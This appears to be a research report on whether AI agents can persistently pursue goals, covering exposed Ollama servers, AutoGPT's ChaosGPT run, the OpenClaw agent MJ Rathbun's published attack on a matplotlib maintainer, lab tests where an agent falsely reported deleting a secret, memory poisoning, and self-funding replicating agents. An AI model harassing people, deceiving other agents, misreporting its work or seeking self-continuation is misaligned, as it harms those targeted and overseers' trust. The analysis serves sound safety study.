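*Silent Brothers*, a joint study by the scanning company Censys and SentinelLABS, a security company's research team, recorded 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. The scans detected 36% of them only once, while a stable core of about 23,000 hosts (13%) produced nearly 76% of all observations. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common model families, in that order, whether ranked by hosts, observations or days online.

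In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned for exposed Ollama servers on all but three days of a year. They found 152,137 internet addresses over the year, but only about 13,000 on an average day. Each day about 775 new addresses appeared and 761 disappeared, and half of all addresses were visible for five days or fewer. An address isn't always a separate machine, because a home connection or rented server can change its address and be counted again.

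More than 48% of the hosts in the SentinelLABS scan advertised tool use, which means that their models support it. Ollama's *show model details* documentation page defines "capabilities" as a list of supported features, so a server can advertise tool use even if nobody has ever connected a tool to it. SentinelLABS took the figure as a sign of systems connected to other software and able to act, but it does not by itself show that the hosts were running agents.

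In the examples in Ollama's *tool calling* guide, the program that contacts the server supplies the tools, runs them and decides whether to call the model again. That program is the scaffold, and it may run on a different machine from the server. An exposed server would therefore look the same to a scanner whether it was supplying text to an agent with an ambitious goal, a customer-service program or nothing.

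Many exposed servers are poorly suited to running agents. The most common model in the scans by Xu and colleagues had only 135 million weights, while the models hobbyists usually run have billions. By January 2026 it was on about 6,400 servers a day, when the daily total was around 15,000. Owners also seem to neglect their machines. Xu and colleagues tracked addresses running versions of Ollama that predated the fixes for five known security flaws, and for each flaw, fewer than 3% had upgraded by the end of the study. A server that stays online for months may be in regular use, or it may be an experiment its owner forgot to switch off.

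Evidence of deliberately removed limits is rarer still. SentinelLABS found standard "uncensored" instructions, which told the model to ignore its safety rules, on 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total. This count is a lower bound because the scan could detect only instructions that the server revealed. It also misses models whose weights have been altered to remove refusals, since they do not need such instructions. The instructions may not work on models that still have their refusals.

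### What no scan can see

Most of the visible modified models are compressed copies of models from a few families, and people use them mostly for chat, sexual content, cybersecurity and document work. A minority of projects are openly malicious, perhaps between 6% and 25%, the shares found in two GitHub searches. WYSU mentions a few individual cases, including a forum user who wanted help with scam calls and was told about Heretic. It also notes that it is hard to learn everything people do with models on their own computers.

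The people most relevant to this question are probably the hardest to observe. An agent whose builder keeps Ollama's default settings will not appear in any scan for exposed servers, even if the agent browses the web all day. The daily scans by Xu and colleagues also could not detect servers behind firewalls, on private networks, on nonstandard ports or at IPv6 addresses. The GitHub searches missed private code, and 10a Labs did not cover other code-sharing and model-hosting sites, such as China's Gitee and ModelScope. Someone who wants attention will publish, but a careful builder with a destructive goal has good reasons to stay where these scans and searches don't reach.

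Many agents could exist undetected because of these gaps, but the gaps are not evidence that they do. The counts show that the parts are cheap and widely available. Only records of particular agents can show whether anyone has assembled those parts into an agent that keeps pursuing a goal.

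## Agents that loop on a goal: AutoGPT and ChaosGPT

AutoGPT is a free program that runs a language model in a loop until it reaches a goal or is stopped. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of a video game company, released it on March 30, 2023. Within a week, an anonymous programmer had given a modified copy the goal of destroying humanity and posted a video of the result under the name ChaosGPT. Press accounts describe the run in enough detail to show how such a loop works and where it stalls.

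### One turn of the loop

The user starts by giving the agent a name, a short description and up to five goals. AutoGPT inserts these into a long block of instructions, which Weng (2023) reprinted in the blog post *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents*. The instructions tell the model to make every decision without asking the user, to choose simple strategies "with no legal complications", and to save important information to files because its short-term memory holds only about 4,000 words. They also list the 20 commands the model may use. Most are for web searches, files and code, but the model can also send a tweet, start a helper agent, do nothing or shut down when the task is complete.

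The model has to reply in a fixed format. Futurism quoted most of ChaosGPT's first reply, which shows what each part is for.

| Part of the reply | Purpose | ChaosGPT's first turn |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts | What to do next | Find the most destructive weapons available to humans |
| Reasoning | Why | Knowing about them would help in planning how to use them |
| Plan | A short list of later steps | Search Google, write an article about the results, work the weapons into a long-term plan |
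| Criticism | A weakness in the approach | It would need help from other GPT agents |
| Command | One command and its inputs | A Google search for "most destructive weapons" |

Only the command has any effect outside the text. AutoGPT runs it, adds the result to the agent's record and calls the model again with as much of the recent record as fits. The model then writes new versions of all five parts.

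*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) describes a version of the program that adds the original goal and instructions at every step. Such an agent therefore can't lose the wording of its goal, though it can easily lose the record of what it has already done.

### Continuous mode

In its normal mode, AutoGPT waited for the user's input after each reply. According to the project's introductory page, *Auto GPT*, the user could approve the proposed command, approve a set number of commands in advance, give feedback or quit.

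Continuous mode removed this pause, so the program ran each command as soon as the model chose it. The AutoGPT user guide advises against the mode because an agent may "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". The user can still stop the program from the keyboard.

The pause was useful for catching repetition as well as for safety. Someone who has to approve every command will probably notice when the agent runs the same search for the third time, and can tell it to try something else. In continuous mode, the model has to detect the repetition from its own record.

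### What ChaosGPT did

The operator ran ChaosGPT in continuous mode and described it to the model as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. A thread on OpenAI's community forum, *ChaosGPT*, lists its five goals with their descriptions:

- Destroy humanity, which the AI views as a threat to its own survival and to the planet.
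- Establish global dominance by accumulating as much power and as many resources as possible.
- Cause chaos and destruction, for its own amusement or as an experiment.
- Control humanity through manipulation, using social media and other channels.
- Attain immortality by ensuring its continued existence, replication and evolution.

These goals are more like a description of a film villain than a task. The goals of destroying humanity and controlling it also conflict, since an agent could not do the second after doing the first.

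The first video, about 25 minutes long, appeared on YouTube on April 5, 2023. The search for weapons led the agent to a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961, which it identified as the most destructive weapon ever detonated. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) recounts that the agent then planned to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons. According to Know Your Meme's *ChaosGPT*, the account posted a tweet at 9:21 that morning asking what would happen if it got a Tsar Bomba. Fifteen minutes later, it posted that human beings were "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence" and that it was committed to eliminating them.

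ChaosGPT also started a helper agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and asked it to research deadly weapons. The helper replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT then produced a plan to deceive the helper and told it to ignore its programming. This also failed, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself.

When Vice first reported on the run, its only effect on the outside world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers. The press coverage then brought an audience. The video had over 119,000 views within a week, and the second tweet had more than 400 likes. The account had about 2,600 followers by the time Vice published a follow-up article, *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'*.

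That article describes a second video, in which the agent ranked its goals by how achievable they were with its current resources. It wrote that destroying humanity might require more power and resources than it had, and it turned to controlling people through manipulation. It planned to read the comments on its earlier tweets, answer them to win supporters, and then research manipulation techniques. On April 9 the account told one person that supporters would be rewarded "under our rule" and another that humanity was doomed. The plan also called for concealing its true intentions, but the account tweeted that "the masses are easily swayed" and added hashtags for domination and control.

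A participant in the forum thread wrote that Twitter had banned the account. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* concluded that ChaosGPT lacked the intelligence and the means to do serious harm, but described it as an example of the "unilateralist's curse", in which it takes only one person to misuse a dangerous technology.

Nearly everything known about the run comes from the operator's videos and tweets. The operator's purpose is unknown, but someone who wanted an audience would have had a reason to publish the most dramatic parts. The public record therefore more likely overstates than understates what the agent could do.

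### Hosted models, not open weights

Know Your Meme reports that the description of the first ChaosGPT video called the agent a modified version of AutoGPT that used OpenAI's official API, the paid service through which outside programs send text to the company's models. ChaosGPT did not run on an open-weight model, although some accounts give the impression that someone had altered its model. Dataconomy wrote that ChaosGPT could disrupt the model's parameters. Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT* wrongly attributed AutoGPT to OpenAI.

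Sources disagree about which model wrote the plans. The Decoder names GPT-3.5, while a participant in the forum thread thought it was mostly GPT-4. AutoGPT could use a stronger model for the main agent and GPT-3.5 for helpers, so the run may have used both. Either way, the operator could not change the weights, and OpenAI could have ended the run by closing one account.

ChaosGPT was unrestricted in that it had a destructive goal and nobody had to approve its commands. Its models could still refuse, as the helper's answer shows. The main model received a long description of a villain at every turn, while AutoGPT sends each new helper only a name, a short task and a prompt. This may be why the main model complied and the helper declined, even though the same company had trained both.

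ChaosGPT's operator also seems to have left in place AutoGPT's standard instruction to avoid legal complications. The Decoder reports that the agent planned to manipulate people only within the law, and this instruction is the likely source of that limit. Removing a model's refusals would not remove this instruction, because it is part of the scaffold's text.

### Why the loops stalled

AutoGPT's developers presented it as an experiment. They warned on its introductory page that it might not perform well on complex real-world business problems, and asked users to share their results if it did. Users soon found that the agents tended to get stuck.

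These agents often repeated themselves. *AgentBench* (2023), an early comparison of 27 models on eight kinds of tasks, found that most unfinished attempts had run out of turns, and that in many of these the model had begun to generate the same output repeatedly. On one set of puzzles, which agents had to solve by asking yes-or-no questions, 82.5% of attempts ended at the turn limit.

Later agents had the same problem. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) took records in which an agent had already repeated a useless action, in some cases six times, and tested whether a model would repeat it again. It reports that agents frequently fall into such loops. One plausible reason is that a language model continues the text it receives, and after six repetitions of an action, a seventh is a likely continuation.

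Lost context makes repetition worse. A few web pages can fill a 4,000-word memory, and the oldest entries then drop out. AutoGPT could save its findings to a file, but this helped only if the model had a record of the file and issued the command to read it. Otherwise, it would treat an earlier search as a new idea. Larger memories have reduced this problem but not ended it. *LifelongAgentBench* (2025) still lists context overflow as one of four common agent failures.

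Many plans also never became actions. The plan was part of the model's reply, and AutoGPT had no mechanism for carrying it out. The model could write a different plan on the next turn without finishing any step of the first. AutoGPT had no command that matched ChaosGPT's intention to work nuclear weapons into its long-term planning, except perhaps the one for writing to a file.

More careful tests showed the same gap between plans and results. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them 12 tasks related to surviving and spreading without human help. The tasks included setting up a Bitcoin wallet and making the agent restart automatically with its computer. The agents often proposed plausible plans and carried out many of the individual steps, but they consistently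 failed to overcome difficulties along the way and completed only the easiest tasks. Unwillingness does not explain the failures, because the researchers replaced refusals by hand so that the models would continue.

ChaosGPT also had no way to tell whether it was getting closer to its goals. In The New Atlantis' *Why I Fired My AI Agent* (2023), the student Clayton O'Dell describes asking AutoGPT to find a highly rated restaurant in Lyon with a free table for two. After getting poor results from Google, he writes, the program rewrote its own code to use a different search engine. AutoGPT could check its results for a suitable restaurant and change its approach if there wasn't one. ChaosGPT's searches returned pages and its tweets appeared online, but neither showed whether it was any closer to destroying humanity. The self-criticism in each reply helped little because it came from the same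 model and relied on the same incomplete record.

### Fifty steps in a row

Even without these problems, a long task is difficult for an agent that occasionally makes mistakes. Mistakes add up over a project in the same way as occasional refusals. If a project takes 50 steps and a single wrong one ruins it, an agent that gets each step right with probability *r* completes the project with probability

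*r*^50

If errors are independent, an agent that is 95% reliable per step has about an 8% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. At 99% reliability the chance is about 61%, and at 99.9% it is about 95%. This helps explain why demonstrations of these agents could look so promising. An agent with 95% reliability gets through the first five steps without a mistake about 77% of the time, so someone who watches only the beginning will usually see it succeed.

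The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. The loops in *MIRAGE-Bench* suggest that they aren't, since an agent that has repeated a wrong action may well do so again. When mistakes cluster, more projects can be free of them. For example, an agent that handles 95% of its projects perfectly and gets every step wrong in the other 5% is also right on 95% of its steps on average, but it completes 95% of its projects, not 8%. Real agents probably fall between these extremes, and we can't tell where from their average reliability per step.

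The calculation also leaves out recovery. If an agent notices and repairs four out of five mistakes, a 5% error rate leaves only 1% of steps uncorrected, and its chance of finishing the 50 steps rises from 8% to 61%. Some recovery was already possible in 2023, when *GAIA*, a test of general assistants, described GPT-4 backtracking and changing its searches when people had chosen suitable tools for it. An unnoticed mistake can lower the chance of success further, because it enters the record and later steps may build on it.

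Compounding error explains failures in projects where each step depends on earlier ones, such as building a working program, but it explains ChaosGPT's failure poorly. A useless search wasted a little time and money but did not prevent the next one, and the agent's goals had no fixed number of steps. Most of the actions in the published record worked, but together they brought the agent no closer to its goals.

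### From AutoGPT's scores to current agents

The first evaluations of AutoGPT are now mainly of historical interest. Yang and colleagues tested AutoGPT-style agents with several models in two simulated environments. In one, the agent had to buy a particular product from an online store with more than a million items. In the other, a text-based game, it had to complete household chores such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop. With GPT-4, the agent succeeded in 24% of the shopping tasks and 48.5% of the chores. With GPT-3.5, it succeeded in 12% and 7.5%. With Vicuna, an open-weight model, it succeeded in none. It failed the shopping tasks because Vicuna could not write its replies in the required format.

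A hobbyist who wanted to build ChaosGPT on open weights in early 2023 might therefore have ended up with an agent that could not run a Google search. *AgentBench* found a similar gap a few months later. Models available only through a company's service scored an average of 2.15, compared with 0.51 for open ones.

AutoGPT with GPT-4 sometimes did worse than GPT-4 alone on *GAIA*, a test of 466 questions that are simple for people but may require web searches, files or calculations. AutoGPT correctly answered 14.4% of the easiest questions, 0.4% of the middle group and none of the hardest, or about 5% overall. People answered between 87% and 94% of each group. GPT-4 with no tools or loop answered 2.6% of the middle group and took seconds, while AutoGPT took nearly 12 minutes.

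Two years later, the best agent in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) answered 64.8% of *GAIA*'s 165 public questions. The earlier figure covers a different set of questions, but that can't explain such a large gap. The newer result comes from Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, so it understates what agents could do by the end of 2026.

Better models seem to account for much of the gain. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* ran GPT-4.1 in two scaffolds, where it scored 49.7% and 50.3%. Claude Opus 4 scored 57.6% in one and 64.8% in the other, but the higher score came from a run at a setting labeled "high", so the setting, the scaffold or both could explain that gap. Even the lower score is far above AutoGPT's. An operator can therefore improve an agent considerably by replacing its model and leaving the loop mostly unchanged.

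Open-weight models have improved as well. The uncensored Gemma models in David and Gervais's experiment used tools well enough to solve many of the ordinary coding tasks, so the formatting failure that stopped Vicuna no longer rules out an agent built on an uncensored model.

Current agents can still get stuck. *CocoaBench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had to solve a picture puzzle and name the letter it formed. The agent spent all 51 of its turns cropping the image and trying to read the clues, and never began to solve the puzzle. It kept making small changes to an approach that was not working, so counting repeated commands would miss this kind of loop.

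A scaffold's own code can also loop without a firm limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) analyzed the code of 6,549 agent projects and found 68 places where this could happen, in 47 of the projects. In one, the program called the model again whenever a reply failed a check, with no cap on attempts. These faults turned up in fewer than 1% of the projects, and they mainly waste money and computing power. An agent that never stops is not necessarily persistent in pursuing a goal, because it may spend the whole time trying to fix the format of one reply.

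### ChaosGPT on the four tests

Between the two videos, the agent moved from researching weapons to winning followers. This was not clearly goal drift, since manipulation was one of its five goals from the start. But the operator supplied those goals, and AutoGPT would have reloaded them at any restart. A participant in the forum thread thought the agent lost its memory whenever its computer was off. If so, the second video showed a new run with the same instructions rather than an agent that had kept to its purpose for several days. Later agents have permanent memory files and schedules, which make it easier to test whether an agent keeps the same goal over time.

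ChaosGPT comes closest to passing the test of *finding a new route*. When the helper declined, the agent tried to persuade it and then did the research itself. When it could not obtain weapons, it turned to manipulation. These were real changes of approach, which an agent stuck on one command does not make. However, each change led to something easier that AutoGPT already had a command for, and none got around the obstacle. After returning to Google, the agent was no closer to obtaining a weapon than it had been before asking for help.

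ChaosGPT failed the test of *gaining from time and resources*. It obtained no money, computing power or access to other systems. Its only measurable gain was in followers, which rose from 19 to about 2,600, and most of them probably came from news stories about an AI whose goal was to destroy humanity. Without that publicity, more running time would have produced more searches and tweets.

ChaosGPT also failed to keep itself running, though immortality was one of its goals. It depended on the operator's computer and paid OpenAI account, and on a Twitter account that Twitter could close. Press accounts of the two videos describe no attempt by the agent to copy itself, rent a server or earn money. A better model might have tried, but ChaosGPT's failure doesn't show whether that model would have kept trying after the first rejected payment or identity check.

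## Agents with standing instructions, memory files and schedules

OpenClaw is a free program that turns a language model into an agent that keeps working between conversations. The programmer Peter Steinberger released it under an earlier name in November 2025, and OpenAI hired him three months later, according to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026). OpenClaw runs the same kind of loop as AutoGPT, but adds text files that carry instructions and memories from one session to the next, a scheduler that wakes the agent, and messaging accounts. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The attack harmed the programmer, although no one is known to have given the agent a destructive goal.

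### What OpenClaw added to the loop

An OpenClaw user first has a short setup conversation with the agent, and the program saves the results as plain text files. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes files for the agent's character, operating instructions, tools, identity and user. OpenClaw adds them to the model's input on every turn, so the model does not have to look them up.

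The parts differ in how well they can preserve a goal across a restart. The table follows OpenClaw's *Quick decision guide* and *AGENTS.md template* as of late 2026. The version that ran in February had most of the same parts.

| Part | What it does | Does it carry a goal across restarts? |
|---|---|---|
| Character file (SOUL.md) | Sets personality, values and tone | Yes, if the goal is in it |
| Operating instructions (AGENTS.md) | Sets working rules and can grant lasting authority for a program of work | Yes |
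| Long-term memory (MEMORY.md) | Stores facts, decisions and lessons | Partly, because the agent should load it only in private chats with its user |
| Daily notes | Record what happened | Partly, as a record of progress |
| Scheduler | Starts jobs at set times, each with its own instructions | Yes, for the task in each job |
| Heartbeat | Wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default | Only if someone has left it a checklist |
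| Messaging accounts | Let people and other agents send it text | No |

The scheduler adds the most to persistence because it lets the agent act when nobody has written to it. At each heartbeat, the agent goes through its checklist and either does something or replies that nothing needs attention. OpenClaw hides the "nothing needs attention" reply from the user. An agent with a large goal could put the intermediate steps on the checklist and work through them day and night.

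The agent can also edit all of these files, including its own instructions. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the default character file, ends with "This file is yours to evolve." The template for operating instructions directs the agent to add lessons to that file. A conclusion from one session can therefore become a standing rule in every later session. Unlike AutoGPT, whose goal stayed fixed, an OpenClaw agent can rewrite its goal. Hermes, a similar program, also has a character file and saved memories. According to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, edits to its character file take effect when a new session starts.

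Other people's text can get into these files too. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) tested a January 2026 version of OpenClaw in a closed environment. Misinformation that an agent read during a background wake-up could enter its memory and influence its behavior in later sessions without the user noticing.

### The rejected contribution

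MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. MJ Rathbun's job was to find bugs in such projects, fix them and submit the fixes. Its GitHub account dates from January 31, 2026, according to the Longterm Wiki. On February 10 it submitted a change to matplotlib, a charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. The change replaced one function with a faster equivalent in three files, and the agent included measurements showing a 36% speedup.

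Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, closed the request. He gives two reasons in his series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The project requires a human who understands each new contribution, and he had written up this problem as a first task for beginners, which took him longer than fixing it would have. The maintainers later concluded that the speedup depended too much on the user's machine, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

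The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words on its own website, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it in the discussion of its code. The post accused Shambaugh of insecurity and prejudice, and of hypocrisy because he had made similar speed improvements himself. It also contained invented facts. GitHub data that Shambaugh collected shows the agent working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the post eight hours into that period.

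During the same period, the agent posted an apology. It promised to read projects' policies before contributing and to keep its replies "focused on the work, not the people". The attack stayed online, and the agent continued to submit code to other projects.

About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. The site withdrew the article and apologized.

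### What the operator had told it

The operator came forward six days after the attack. They had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. They had told it to blog frequently about its work and to create scheduled reminders for almost everything, including finding projects, submitting fixes and answering comments.

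The operator's other messages were short. Typical ones were "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew criticism, they wrote "you should act more professional". In a statement, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests that the operator left out a "not".

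The character file that MJ Rathbun's operator shared described the agent as a "scientific programming God". It included instructions to have strong opinions, push back when right and support free speech. The rules prohibited being an "asshole" and leaking private information, and everything else was "fair game". A July 2026 copy of OpenClaw's default file includes an instruction to ask before acting externally when in doubt. MJ Rathbun's file has no such line, although the default may have been different in February. The late-2026 default requires a check only before public actions that nobody asked for, so it might not have stopped an agent whose operator had asked for frequent blog posts.

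Shambaugh found no conventional jailbreak, meaning a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, for example through layers of role-play. He thinks ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if someone asked for it on their websites. A commenter on his blog objected that asking for an emotional response to discrimination would produce much the same text. If the operator's account is true, the model received only a rejection, a combative character and general permission to reply, without even a request of that kind.

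### Three explanations

Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an AI.

Shambaugh gives several reasons to think the agent acted on its own. It researched him and wrote two posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have. The posts have many typical features of AI writing, while the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. The agent also apologized and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll. It later commented that its operator's guidance had come only after the incident, but Shambaugh considers that comment too confused to rely on.

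The 75% includes both the possibility that the operator wrote a combative character file and the possibility that the agent made it more combative through its own edits. Misspelled lines such as "Your a scientific programming God!" look human, but many others look like AI writing. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" and the line on free speech had entered the file. They also said the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, where it could have picked up ideas from other agents. Shambaugh thinks a mixture of human and AI edits is most likely. The file's edit history could settle this, and he had asked for it before the operator came forward.

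The argument that the operator directed the agent rests on how little anyone can check. The operator is anonymous, the character file could be fake, and the only activity logs come from GitHub. The operator could have sent instructions at any time during the 59 hours and had a possible motive, since a story about an autonomous agent was sure to attract attention. Someone also launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story going viral, although Shambaugh suspects this was the work of unconnected opportunists.

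The speed and the regular activity through three nights are strong evidence against a human posing as an AI. Some evidence supports that explanation, since no attack of this kind had happened before and research suggests that people often pose as agents on Moltbook.

Most of this evidence is strong evidence against a human having typed the text, but it does little to rule out a short instruction from the operator. The prose, the speed and the 59 hours would all look the same if the operator had sent the agent a single line telling it to retaliate. The choice between 75% and 20% therefore depends mostly on motives and on whether one believes the operator.

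### The skeptics' case

Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied*, published before the operator came forward, pointed to an earlier post on the agent's blog titled "Today's Topic". The post was an unfilled template, with brackets where an insight and an "interesting finding" should go. Gizmodo concluded that someone had directed the agent to churn out excitable posts, and that a careless person was responsible for the result.

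The operator's account partly confirmed this. They had told the agent to blog often and to document its dealings with people on GitHub, so a public post about the rejection was close to its assigned work. Those instructions don't explain the hostility, but the character file partly explains it.

A reader of Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. The shared file doesn't fully answer this, because it leaves out the messages and the order of events. Repeating the run would not answer it either. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, found that behavior differed between runs even when its researchers held constant everything they could control. Someone with all of MJ Rathbun's files could estimate how often such an agent attacks people, but could not establish what happened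 on February 11.

404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reported a similar case. In March 2026, an agent named Tom wrote several blog posts complaining about Wikipedia's editors, who had banned it from contributing. This second example makes it more plausible that an agent with a blog will respond to a ban or rejection by writing about it, though here too it is unclear what the operator had asked for.

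### How much humans steer agents on Moltbook

Moltbook opened on January 28, 2026, and many of its agents run on the program OpenClaw. Within days, agents there had apparently founded a religion called Crustafarianism and written manifestos about the obsolescence of humanity. The security company Wiz then found an unprotected database that let anyone read and change the site's contents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reported that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million registered agents. A Wiz researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

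Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate autonomous agents from human-directed ones by timing alone. An agent that posts only when its schedule wakes it should post at fairly even intervals, and a person who prompts it at odd moments breaks the rhythm. Li measured this for each account:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Li measured how regularly each account posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average. Gaps of 3.5, 4 and 4.5 hours give a value of about 0.1, while gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 11.7 hours have the same average but give about 1.4. Li treated values below 0.5 as autonomous and values above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six viral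 phenomena on the site and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

In this study, Li found that about 55% of the accounts that could be classified posted irregularly. Shambaugh cites the study as showing that humans posing as bots produced about 54% of Moltbook's activity, which is a stronger claim than the finding supports.

Li checked the method against a 44-hour shutdown, after which operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This is decent evidence that irregular accounts had more attentive operators, but an attentive operator does not necessarily choose what the agent writes.

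Irregular timing can also have other causes. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) points out that an agent may wake off schedule because another agent mentioned it, or miss a post because someone closed a laptop. One agent in that study wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, 19% of them less than a second after the previous one. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of the most active accounts and found that 99 were irregular, though many typically acted more than once a minute. These figures show that a program can easily look irregular, but they include comments, which Li left out, so they do not directly contradict Li's results.

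Estimates of human control therefore vary widely. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) applied Li's threshold to 10,659 agents matched with their owners and classified 20.1% as human-influenced. A stricter test requiring at least three of four suspicious timing patterns flagged 8.8%.

No timing test can detect steering through an agent's files. An agent that posts every four hours about the end of humanity would pass Li's test even if its owner had written that theme into its character file. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that Moltbook's agents "are not fully autonomous", because their owners' files shape their opinions, style and topics. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* found a link between how owners and their agents behaved. The link hardly changed when the researchers excluded accounts that a person might have been controlling directly, so it does not seem to depend on owners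 prompting individual posts.

### OpenClaw agents in the laboratory

In early 2026, Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents around the clock while 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. Shapira and colleagues could observe both the agents and the people instructing them. Four agents used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email, chat accounts, unrestricted use of the command line and permission to rewrite their own instructions.

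Despite their freedom, the agents rarely started anything on their own. They usually asked for detailed instructions, and one named Ash did so even after its owner told it to act autonomously. Scheduled tasks often failed to run because of software bugs. An upgrade fixed some of the bugs, but the researchers still saw no agent use its schedule to work toward a larger goal unless a person explicitly told it to. MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of activity fit this pattern, since its operator had told it to schedule almost everything.

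The longest run lasted at least nine days. A researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages and add a follow-up question each time. The agents used about 60,000 tokens, designed a coordination system that nobody had requested, and set up a background job to check for new messages indefinitely. They had no goal to reach, so the length of the exchange is weak evidence of persistence. The researchers had arranged it after an earlier conversation that also seemed endless, though a person turned out to have been stepping in every few messages to keep that one going.

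The agents' reports of their own success were unreliable. A researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret, but Ash had no tool for deleting email. It eventually wiped its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone, though its owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. An agent that records a false success in its memory may never return to the task.

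Ash was also easily swayed. Another researcher, upset that Ash had published names without permission, got it to delete the names from its memory and agree to leave the chat server. Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but answered whenever someone new addressed it. Its owner then got it to reverse its agreement to leave with a single message.

The agents sometimes did much better. One set up an email service over several hours by comparing providers, correcting its wrong assumptions and trying again after failures. Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures and did not measure how often each kind occurred, so their study cannot show how common such successes are. But it shows that reloading instructions isn't enough to make an agent follow them. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reviewed the incidents and found one in which the original constraint was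 still in the model's input but no longer affected the model's behavior.

### How persistent MJ Rathbun was

MJ Rathbun kept the same goal through many separate wake-ups and was still submitting code days after the attack. Its files and scheduled jobs would have reminded it of the task each time. But if the agent had gradually rewritten its character file, its manner had drifted even while its task stayed the same. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the agent's consistency came from the operator, who could change the files or send a message at any time.

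The attack can count as *finding a new route*, because Shambaugh reads it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. If he is right, the agent tried this route once. It then apologized and moved on to other projects, without looking for a human to sponsor the change, revising the code to answer the maintainers' objections or putting more pressure on Shambaugh. A persistent optimizer would probably have apologized only if it expected that to help get the code accepted.

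There is no sign that the agent benefited from more time and resources. More hours produced more submissions and blog posts, but the rejected change never entered matplotlib. The agent became famous mainly because Shambaugh and the press wrote about it, much as ChaosGPT had gained most of its followers through news coverage.

The agent needed none of these abilities to harm Shambaugh. One post was enough, and the agent could write it in minutes as a by-product of an ordinary coding job. Someone who wanted to harass people could ask for such posts directly, and an uncensored model would be less likely to refuse. That would be a serious problem even if no agent pursued a goal for more than a few hours.

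MJ Rathbun's operator kept it running by supplying a virtual machine, accounts and access to several companies' models. The agent's GitHub account went inactive after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down.

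## Agents that must pay for their own running costs

MJ Rathbun could work through three nights only because its operator paid for a server and for access to several companies' models. An agent needs an income, somewhere to run and accounts that stay open if it is to keep running after its operator loses interest. A few projects have tried to build such agents with cryptocurrency, which a program can hold and spend without a bank. In Spore.fun, which opened in December 2024, each agent had to attract buyers for its own token or shut down. In February 2026 Conway Research released Automaton, a free program for agents that stop when they can no longer pay their bills.

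### What an agent would have to earn

In 2024 the testing organization METR described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents that no one controls earn money, buy computing power and make more copies of themselves. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the path to such an agent into four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What would still stop it |
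|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools, while a sponsor supplies its accounts and computing power | Ending the program or canceling its access |
| 2 | Earn enough to cover its costs | Shutting down its server or account |
| 3 | Start copies of itself on other machines | Removing copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4 | Also revise its methods and code as conditions change | Probably no single company or authority |

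To get from level 1 to level 2, an agent has to break even:

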